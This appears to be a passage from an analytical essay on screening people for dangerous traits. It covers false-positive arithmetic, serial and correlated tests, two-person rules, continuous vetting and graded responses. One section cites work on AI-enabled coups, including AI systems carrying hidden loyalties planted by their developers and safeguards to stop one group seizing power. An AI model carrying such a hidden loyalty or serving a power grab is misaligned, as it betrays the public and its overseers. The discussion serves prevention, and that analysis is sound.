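Hindsight makes the warning signs look more useful than they were. The panel started with one man whom the FBI had already identified and looked for signs of danger in his past. To learn how well those signs would have worked as a test, the panel would also have needed to read the records of scientists who never harmed anybody. Suppose 10,000 people work with dangerous pathogens, one of them will attack the public, and 1% of the others have equally worrying records. An investigator who read every file would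 find about 101 worrying ones, and all but one would belong to people who would never carry out an attack.

This objection would be stronger if the panel had invented a new standard after the attacks, but the panel found that Ivins would have failed the existing standard for a "secret" clearance. Moving 101 people to other laboratory work might also be justified if it prevented five deaths, and certainly would be if it prevented 5,000.

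The dispute is over how far such checks should go. In *Lessons not learned*, Culp (2013) describes how two expert bodies considered and rejected stricter checks on pathogen researchers in general, such as annual psychological assessments and off-duty observation, partly because these might flag innocent researchers and drive talented ones away. They preferred a supportive culture in which troubled researchers would give up their access voluntarily. Culp replies that they gave little evidence that this works, that neither body considered the possibility of mass casualties, and that workers in nuclear weapons and electronic intelligence widely accept very intrusive monitoring.

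Culp is right that the evidence was weak on both sides, but the stricter approach could also make some attacks more likely if it kept people away from psychiatrists. Ivins committed several burglaries without being caught and told only his psychiatrists about them. If employers routinely read psychiatric records, as the panel recommended, people like him would have a strong reason to tell their psychiatrists less or to avoid treatment. Reynolds (2011), in *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review*, reports the panel's finding that only involuntary psychiatric treatment stopped Ivins from carrying out a mass shooting.

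### Whether an enormous cost justifies very wide exclusion

Someone who fears permanent dictatorship could easily say that a miss is a million times as bad as a wrong exclusion. The decision rule would then exclude everyone, including candidates who passed the test.

The rule goes wrong here because it assumes that nothing bad happens when a programme excludes someone. If a country needs a head of government, excluding one candidate puts another in office, and the replacement may be dangerous too. The benefit of an exclusion is then:

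(candidate's chance of having the trait − replacement's chance) × harm of a miss − harm of the exclusion

Replacing a flagged candidate with a cleared one reduces the chance that the officeholder has the trait from 7.5% to about 0.2%, which is well worth doing if a miss would be terrible. Replacing one cleared candidate with another does not reduce the expected harm, however bad a miss would be. Very high stakes therefore justify choosing the safest available person, but not excluding everyone.

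Exclusion can also increase the danger. Suppose a flagged candidate's only serious rival leads an armed movement whose leaders have an 8.5% chance of having the trait, one of the higher rates calculated earlier for people who have risen to power. Excluding the candidate would raise the chance that a dangerous person takes office by about one percentage point, and the case against doing so grows stronger the more harm a dangerous ruler would do.

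The replacement may also be less capable. At the invented rates of grave harm used earlier (1 in 20 with the trait, 1 in 500 without it), replacing a flagged candidate with a cleared one would reduce the chance of such harm by about 0.35 percentage points, or 1 in 290. If the replacement's lower competence raised the chance of an equally bad blunder by more than this, excluding the flagged candidate would do more harm than good.

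Past a certain point, stricter selection favours people who are good at taking the test. If a government appointed only the 25 candidates with the lowest scores, the chance that any of them had the trait would be less than 1 in 4,000 under the bell-curve model. But if one of the 10 dangerous candidates knew exactly which answers look best, that person would be among the lowest scorers and would be certain to get a post. If the government instead chose at random from everyone below the ordinary cutoff, the chance of appointing someone with the trait would be only about 8%.

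This replacement argument applies to posts that someone has to fill. It is much weaker for deciding who may handle a pathogen, because a laboratory can often leave a position empty or stop the work. If the work is dangerous enough and has little value, excluding everyone may be the right decision.

Another difficulty is that tiny probabilities multiplied by vast harms can justify almost anything. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. Excluding a candidate saves 8,000 lives on average if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by one in a million, but less than a hundredth of a life if it reduces it by one in a trillion. No study of personality could distinguish these two reductions, so the decision depends entirely on the screener's guess. The reply on Overcoming Bias makes a related point with the legal saying "bad cases make bad law", which warns against designing rules around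 extreme examples.

Screeners should still take unlikely catastrophes into account, as laboratories and armies routinely do. But a screener who relies on such a guess should check whether the decision would change if the guess were a hundred times too high. The screener should also apply the same guess to the chance that a harmless candidate, if accepted, would prevent a catastrophe. Such a candidate is just as hypothetical as a dangerous one who would cause a catastrophe, and excluding them could lead to as many deaths.

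Bostrom suggests that if easily made bombs had already destroyed several great cities, many people would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. A government might do this by detaining anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting such an attack. Bostrom also mentions a milder policy of keeping these people away from the necessary equipment. Yet even the 1% threshold would not cover the candidates flagged in the running example, whose average chance of doing grave harm in a powerful post is about 0.6%.

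Wide exclusion also gives power to whoever controls it. An official who could exclude anyone on the slightest suspicion could remove an opponent without falsifying a result. The head of such a programme would hold one of the most powerful posts in the country, and people with the trait might want the job for that reason.

Bostrom acknowledges a similar danger in the mass surveillance that might be needed to stop the apocalyptic residual. A government could build the system in advance and barely use it, but a later one could turn it against the population. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and thinks the risk might still be worth taking, although the paper gives no overall verdict. Anyone whose main fear is a permanent dictatorship should be especially reluctant to build the tools a dictator would need.

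### Limiting what one person can do

Organisations can also reduce the harm that a missed person can do. A two-person rule, for example, requires two people to act together to open a vault, launch a weapon or handle a pathogen.

In the running example, the chance that a randomly chosen cleared candidate has the trait is 1 in 447. The chance that two randomly chosen cleared candidates both have it is about 1 in 400,000. Without the test, the chance for two of the original 1,000 candidates is about 1 in 11,000. If two dangerous people would have to cooperate to do any harm, a two-person rule alone therefore protects much better than the invented test alone.

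A pair can fail if the second person is merely obedient, careless or frightened. If 1 in 10 colleagues would go along with anything, the chance that a pair of cleared people fails is at least about 1 in 4,500. The chance is higher if a dangerous person can choose the partner. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a bank in Northern Ireland whose vault would open only if two managers worked together. In 2004, thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, forced the managers to help and escaped with £26 million. No personality test would have prevented this, because the managers were protecting their families.

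A two-person rule also doesn't stop one person from memorizing information and leaving with it. It makes work take longer, and work stops when a partner is ill. Culp quotes the microbiologist Richard Ebright, who wanted a two-person rule, video monitoring and psychological assessments for scientists handling the most dangerous pathogens. The US government updated its rules in 2012 without requiring any additional screening or monitoring.

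Laboratories can also give fewer people access. If only 50 of the 893 cleared candidates have access, the chance that at least one person with access has the trait falls from about 89% to about 11%. This helps about as much as raising the test's sensitivity from 80% to 99%, and is probably much easier.

Limiting the number of people with access can be a mistake, however, when the danger is that one person will seize power. Davidson and colleagues want more people to have access to advanced AI, or at least to know how its owners are using it, because a small group with exclusive access could overpower everyone else. The aims of limiting and widening access conflict when the same AI system could help a lone attacker build a weapon and help its owner stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues suggest sharing the most dangerous capabilities with several independent groups, including government bodies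 and outside auditors, but not with the public. Few people could then use the system alone, and many could discover misuse and stop it.

They also recommend dividing authority over AI by having separate teams control different stages of a system's development and several people review its code. Armies would buy AI from more than one supplier, and no single person would command enough military AI to carry out a coup. Independent auditors would check AI systems for hidden loyalties, since a company's own chief executive might have put them there.

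Dividing authority works only if the people who share it are independent. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the coup's leaders at one point held all three of the briefcases used to authorise a Soviet nuclear launch, according to sources that Bostrom cites. Several military AI systems could likewise fail together if they all came from the same AI project. Spreading authority can also add to the danger. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner whom Bostrom cites, claimed that for much of the Cold War the authority to launch American nuclear weapons extended several levels down the chain of command. If any one of those officers could act alone, each additional officer made it more likely that a dangerous one had the power to launch.

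The remaining option is to remove a dangerous person after the test has missed them. If a bad official does the same amount of damage each year, removing him after one year of a five-year term prevents 80% of the damage. The decision to remove him is also based on what he has done in the post, which is usually better evidence than a personality test taken beforehand.

Organisations are often slow to act. Bunn and Sagan describe Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. He had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues for years. Removing an officer was so complicated that nobody at his hospital began the process, and the Army was reluctant to lose a psychiatrist. His formal evaluations were all positive, and the Army destroyed the more detailed local files on officers whenever they changed postings. According to CBS News, the Army granted Ivins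 a security clearance in 2004, three years after the anthrax letters, and withdrew his access to the strain used in them only in November 2007, after the FBI had searched his house.

Making removal easier would help with these delays, but it would also make it easier to remove honest people. A president who can dismiss any official on suspicion can dismiss the ones who would have resisted a coup. It would be safer to allow quick, temporary suspensions of access and require an independent body to approve permanent removals.

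Removal does not help against someone who can do all the damage in a day or who has become too powerful to remove. Davidson and colleagues accept that a leader could dismantle many of the safeguards they propose while seizing power. They expect some, such as government oversight and contract terms built into the AI itself, to be more durable because no single leader could cancel them. They want these in place before AI can give real help with a coup.

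## Combining tests and deciding what follows a result

A flag from the invented test raises a candidate's chance of having the trait from 1% to 7.5%. Most people wouldn't end a career on that evidence alone, but they would take it into account when filling a very powerful post. The programme therefore needs to find out more about the 107 people it has flagged.

### A second test for the people flagged

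Suppose those 107 people take a second test, also with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If its errors are independent of the first test's errors, it flags an average of 6.4 of the 8 dangerous candidates and 9.9 of the 99 harmless ones. About 39% of the people flagged twice have the trait. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the second flag multiplies the odds of 8:99 by another 8, giving 64:99.

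The programme also misses more dangerous candidates. The first test clears 2 of the 10 and the second clears another 1.6, for a total of 3.6.

Fienberg's committee calls this serial testing, because people take each test only if they failed the one before. Doctors do it routinely. They may biopsy a woman with a suspicious mammogram, but they wouldn't biopsy every woman who comes for screening. In the example, only 107 people take the second test instead of 1,000, so it can be slower, more expensive and more intrusive than the first.

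Cancer screening works well partly because a biopsy is much more accurate than a mammogram. For spies, no more accurate test was available to follow the polygraph. At the Department of Energy, the second stage was an investigation, and Fienberg's committee understood that it almost always cleared employees who had not confessed to anything. This would happen if nearly everyone who failed was innocent, but also if investigators could not recognise a spy who kept quiet. If the polygraph flagged 8 out of 10 spies and only a quarter of those 8 confessed, 2 would be removed.

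### When two tests make the same mistakes

The 39% figure is too high if the people who wrongly fail the first test tend to fail the second as well. Suppose half of the false positives and nine-tenths of the real cases fail again. That leaves 49.5 harmless people and 7.2 dangerous ones, so only about 13% of the people with two flags have the trait. The second flag has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 (90% divided by 50%) instead of 8.

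A second test like this is hardly better than a stricter cutoff on the first. Under the bell-curve model, raising the first test's cutoff until it caught 7.2 dangerous candidates would flag about 61 harmless ones, compared with 49.5 after both tests. A second test helps much more if its errors are independent of the first test's. A single test that caught 6.4 dangerous candidates would flag about 38 harmless ones, while two independent tests would flag about 10.

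Errors repeat when two tests draw on the same source. Two questionnaires depend on how candidates describe themselves, so a harmless candidate who is frank about enjoying power may sound narcissistic on both, and a dangerous one who knows what to hide may pass both. Interviews with acquaintances have the same weakness if two investigators talk to the same people, because one resentful former deputy could lead both to flag the candidate.

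Errors can also spread from one assessor to the next. Fienberg's committee explained that when several examiners judge a polygraph chart separately, averaging their verdicts tends to cancel out individual mistakes. If they see each other's verdicts first, they will agree more often, but their final decision will probably be less accurate.

According to the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?*, a manager in its reliability programme for nuclear workers considers a supervisor's review, a medical assessment and drug and alcohol tests before making a recommendation. A security specialist then receives the recommendation along with the reviews. The specialist may notice a pattern that no single report shows, but is also likely to be influenced by the manager's opinion. Asking each reviewer to write down a judgement before reading the others' conclusions would reduce this influence.

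The US military's Personnel Reliability Program, which covers people who work with nuclear weapons, also uses several kinds of evidence. ClearanceJobs (2025) summarises the selection rules in the programme's manual, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015). An official reviews the person's security investigation, personnel file and health records, then interviews them. Everyone selected is subject to drug tests and regular observation at work, and people in some command-and-control posts may also have to take random polygraph tests. A second source of evidence helps only if it concerns the trait and its errors differ from those of the first. For example, charm may help a person in the interview but doesn't affect a drug test, though the drug test provides no information about callousness.

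A company can check whether two tests make the same mistakes by giving both to 1,000 harmless people. The first test should wrongly flag about 100 of them. If the second test flags about 10 of those 100, its false positives are independent of the first test's, but if it flags 50, the two tests share many of their mistakes. Checking this among dangerous people is harder because it requires confirmed cases. Fienberg's committee found no study that directly measured how much the polygraph added to background checks, interviews or psychological tests.

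### Flagging on either test or on both

The programme could also give both tests to everybody and flag anyone who failed either. The table compares the two rules, first with independent errors and then with the repeated errors described above.

| Rule | Dangerous candidates caught, out of 10 | Harmless candidates flagged, out of 990 | Chance that a flag is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 8 | 99 | 7.5% |
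| Fail both, independent errors | 6.4 | 10 | 39% |
| Fail both, repeated errors | 7.2 | 50 | 13% |
| Fail either, independent errors | 9.6 | 188 | 4.9% |
| Fail either, repeated errors | 8.8 | 149 | 5.6% |

The rules differ only in how they treat candidates who fail one test and pass the other. If the errors are independent, the odds against such a candidate having the trait are about 56 to 1. Excluding anyone who fails either test therefore makes sense only if a miss is more than 56 times as bad as a wrong exclusion. Otherwise, only people who fail both should be excluded.

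Both rules discard information, because they treat a narrow failure like an extreme one. Fienberg's committee expected statistical methods that weigh all the test scores together to do better. But these methods need a lot of data. Five tests with five possible scores each can produce 3,125 combinations of scores. At a base rate of 1%, researchers would have to examine more than 300,000 people to find an average of one dangerous person per combination. Statisticians can manage with fewer people by assuming a simple relationship between the tests. Even then, a formula will usually look more accurate on the people used to develop it than on anyone else.

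The agencies the committee studied generally relied on officials' judgement instead. The committee repeatedly asked the Energy Department for its manual on combining polygraph results with other evidence. Officials first said the manual was privileged, and later that they were still writing it.

### Testing the same people every year

A programme might test everyone annually to catch people who become dangerous in office. If the errors are independent from year to year, a harmless person has a 90% chance of passing each test and a 59% chance of passing five in a row. The other 41%, or about 405 of the 990 harmless people, fail at least once. Over 30 years, about 96% would. Each test would need a specificity of about 98% to keep the share of harmless people who fail at least once in five years to 10%.

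The errors in a yearly personality test are unlikely to be fully independent, because people tend to give similar answers each year. In the extreme case, the same 99 harmless people fail every time. Nobody else is wrongly flagged, but the later tests add no information about people whose character has not changed.

A programme could act only on people who fail at least three times in five years. If errors are independent from year to year, about 9.4 of the 10 dangerous people and 8.5 of the 990 harmless ones would be flagged, so slightly more than half of those flagged would have the trait. But if the same people fail every year, this rule flags the same people as a single test. Either way, it leaves every dangerous person in office for at least two years after the first test.

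### Checks triggered by conduct

An organisation can watch for events that suggest a problem instead of repeating a test. The US government now does this with most of the employees and contractors it vets. According to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, continuous vetting replaces periodic reinvestigations with automated checks of public and government records. It also uses information from the person's own agency and some investigations at set times or after particular events. An alert prompts officials to investigate further.

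The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations, ended periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, in June 2026. By then, continuous vetting covered 78% of the vetted workforce, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which oversees the reform, rated its own progress on managing risk "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

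The number of false alarms in such a system depends on how often harmless people do something that triggers an alert. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a recruitment site, puts the rate at about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people. If every alert concerned a different person, about 23% of staff would have one within five years, compared with the 41% of harmless staff who would fail at least one of five annual tests. This comparison is rough, because some alerts concern real problems and some people have several. Investigators can also check an alert about an event, for example by finding out whether an arrest took place and what happened afterwards, whereas a high questionnaire score gives them no event to check.

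Even so, checking alerts takes a lot of work. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter and took an average of 13 days to review them. It rated 92% as low risk, 6% as medium and 2% as high, so about 10,000 were high risk. This count must use a much broader definition of an alert than the rate of 1.13 per 100 people, which would produce only about 47,000 alerts a quarter among the 4.18 million people covered in DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

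Delays can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. A security executive at the contractor MANTECH said that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new jobs. The backlog of alerts that needed a fuller investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

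Agencies also have to act on what they find. Newhouse (2026), in *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*, describes an inspector general's report on a failure to do so. Homeland Security officials disputed the report, saying it was wrong to suggest that the employees had held national security positions for years without appropriate vetting.

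Automated record checks would work less well for malevolence, because a callous person with good self-control may never have an arrest or an unpaid debt. A programme for powerful people would need other triggers, such as punishing a critic, ignoring a court order or receiving repeated complaints from staff. Rivals could invent some of these complaints, so complaints too should lead to an inquiry before any other action.

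### Matching the response to the probability

The decision rule for setting a cutoff allowed only two choices, appointing a candidate or excluding them. A programme can also investigate further, supervise the person more closely or give them less authority, for instance by requiring a second signature. These responses harm a harmless person less than exclusion does, but they also prevent less of the harm a dangerous person would do.

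Let p be the candidate's chance of having the trait. Moving from a milder response to a stricter one is worthwhile when

p × extra harm prevented > (1 − p) × extra harm to a harmless candidate

The table applies this rule with invented figures. Excluding a harmless candidate counts as 1 unit of harm, and an unrestrained dangerous person does 10 units on average. Each response includes the milder ones above it.

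| Response | Harm to a harmless candidate | Share of a dangerous person's harm prevented | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further inquiry | 0.01 | 20% | 0.5% |
| Closer supervision | 0.1 | 40% | 4% |
| Narrower authority | 0.4 | 70% | 9% |
| Exclusion | 1 | 100% | 17% |

For example, excluding a candidate instead of granting narrower authority does 0.6 units more harm if the candidate is harmless and prevents another 3 units if the candidate is dangerous. Exclusion is worthwhile when p, the probability that the candidate is dangerous, is above 0.6 ÷ 3.6, or about 17%.

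With these figures, every untested candidate warrants some inquiry, because the 1% base rate is above the 0.5% threshold. A candidate who passes the invented test has about a 0.2% chance of having the trait and needs no extra inquiry. A candidate with one flag has a 7.5% chance, which justifies closer supervision. Two flags mean a 13% chance if the tests overlap, which justifies narrower authority, and a 39% chance if the tests are independent, which justifies exclusion.

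If appointment and exclusion were the only choices, the threshold for exclusion would be about 9%. The option of narrower authority raises it to 17%, because that option already prevents most of the harm. An organisation that can supervise people well therefore needs stronger evidence before it excludes anyone. If a dangerous person would do 50 units of harm instead of 10, the threshold for exclusion falls to about 4%, and a single flag is enough to justify exclusion.

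A laboratory worker's manager can easily supervise them more closely, but a head of government has no manager, so courts, auditors and the legislature would have to do it. If they cannot, the table's milder responses prevent little harm, and the case for excluding a flagged candidate becomes stronger.

Existing programmes use graded responses too. According to Biometric Update, DCSA may respond to a continuous vetting alert by helping the person deal with the problem, or by suspending or revoking their clearance.

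The nuclear Personnel Reliability Program allows temporary and permanent removal, according to GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992). It encourages people to step aside temporarily if stress or illness might affect their judgement, and an official must approve their return. Removal is separate from any disciplinary action, which should make people more willing to admit a problem, although they may still worry about their careers.

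### The danger of a pass

A pass can lead colleagues and supervisors to stop watching someone. Fienberg's committee warned that relying too heavily on the polygraph might loosen ordinary security precautions, making it easier for a spy who passed to steal secrets. The committee did not say how large this effect would be.

A weak test can do more harm than good if it leads supervisors to relax. In an organisation with 10 dangerous employees, ordinary supervision might stop half of them before they do harm, so 5 do harm without a test. A lenient test that catches 2 leaves 8, and 4 of those do harm if supervision stays the same. But if supervisors relax because everyone left has passed, and stop only 30% of the 8, an average of 5.6 do harm, which is more than without the test.

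The invented test catches 8 of the 10 dangerous employees, so it would still reduce the harm even if supervision stopped completely. Relaxing supervision is therefore most dangerous in programmes that fail very few people, as several US polygraph programmes seemed to.

GAO describes two cases, from a 1991 Navy report, in which warning signs did not reach the nuclear programme's supervisors. One serviceman talked about suicide and reincarnation, but his colleagues did not report it because he was always "joking around". He later killed himself on guard duty. In the other case, colleagues knew that a member of the programme carried an unauthorised handgun, drank too much and talked about having no problem killing anyone. This person killed three people and then died by suicide.

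The colleagues may have trusted the programme's certification, or they may have disliked informing on someone they worked with. The Navy emphasised this reluctance. A Defense Department official told GAO that reports from colleagues rarely alerted supervisors to problems. The department then drafted a rule that required everyone in the programme to report worrying behaviour and warned that failing to do so could cast doubt on their own reliability. Such a rule should produce more reports, but more of them would probably concern harmless people.

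### What removal figures can show

About 66,500 people were in the nuclear programme in 1990, including 1,800 civilians. GAO found that for several years the programme had permanently removed less than 4% of its members annually. At its 1990 size, 4% would be about 2,660 people. The reasons for removal included substance abuse, negligence, conviction for a serious offence and poor physical or mental health.

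Many of these removals were probably sensible, because a careless or drunk technician is a hazard near a nuclear weapon, whatever his intentions. But the total does not show how many of the people removed would have done serious harm. Removal took away their opportunity to do it.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 members would deliberately misuse a weapon, which would be 6 or 7 people in 1990. If the programme removed all of them in one year, they would make up about 1 in 400 of 2,660 removals. The total could be the same even if the programme removed none of them. A long period without a disaster would not show that the programme had removed them either, because physical locks and two-person rules might have stopped them anyway.

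The removal rate also depends on the standards that officials apply. At one site, GAO examined 54 personnel records and found six people who had used drugs before joining the military. One had admitted using marijuana 20 to 30 times in high school. Officials had certified all six without recording why, and the rules gave little guidance on how serious or recent drug use had to be to disqualify someone. The department's revised rules allowed experimental marijuana use up to six times. Under those rules, officials could have rejected the person who admitted using it 20 to 30 times without learning anything new. A rise in removals after such a change would not mean the workforce had become more dangerous.

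Figures from newer programmes have the same limitation, and some are also wrong. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 63% of 305 statistics on security clearances, from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024, were inaccurate or incomplete. For continuous vetting, GAO put the share at 86%.

An agency could learn more by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of files, including those of people who kept their posts, without knowing what officials had decided. If the reviewers often disagreed with the officials, the agency would know that its decisions were inconsistent. But agreement would not prove the decisions right, since the reviewers would be reading the same files and might make the same mistakes.
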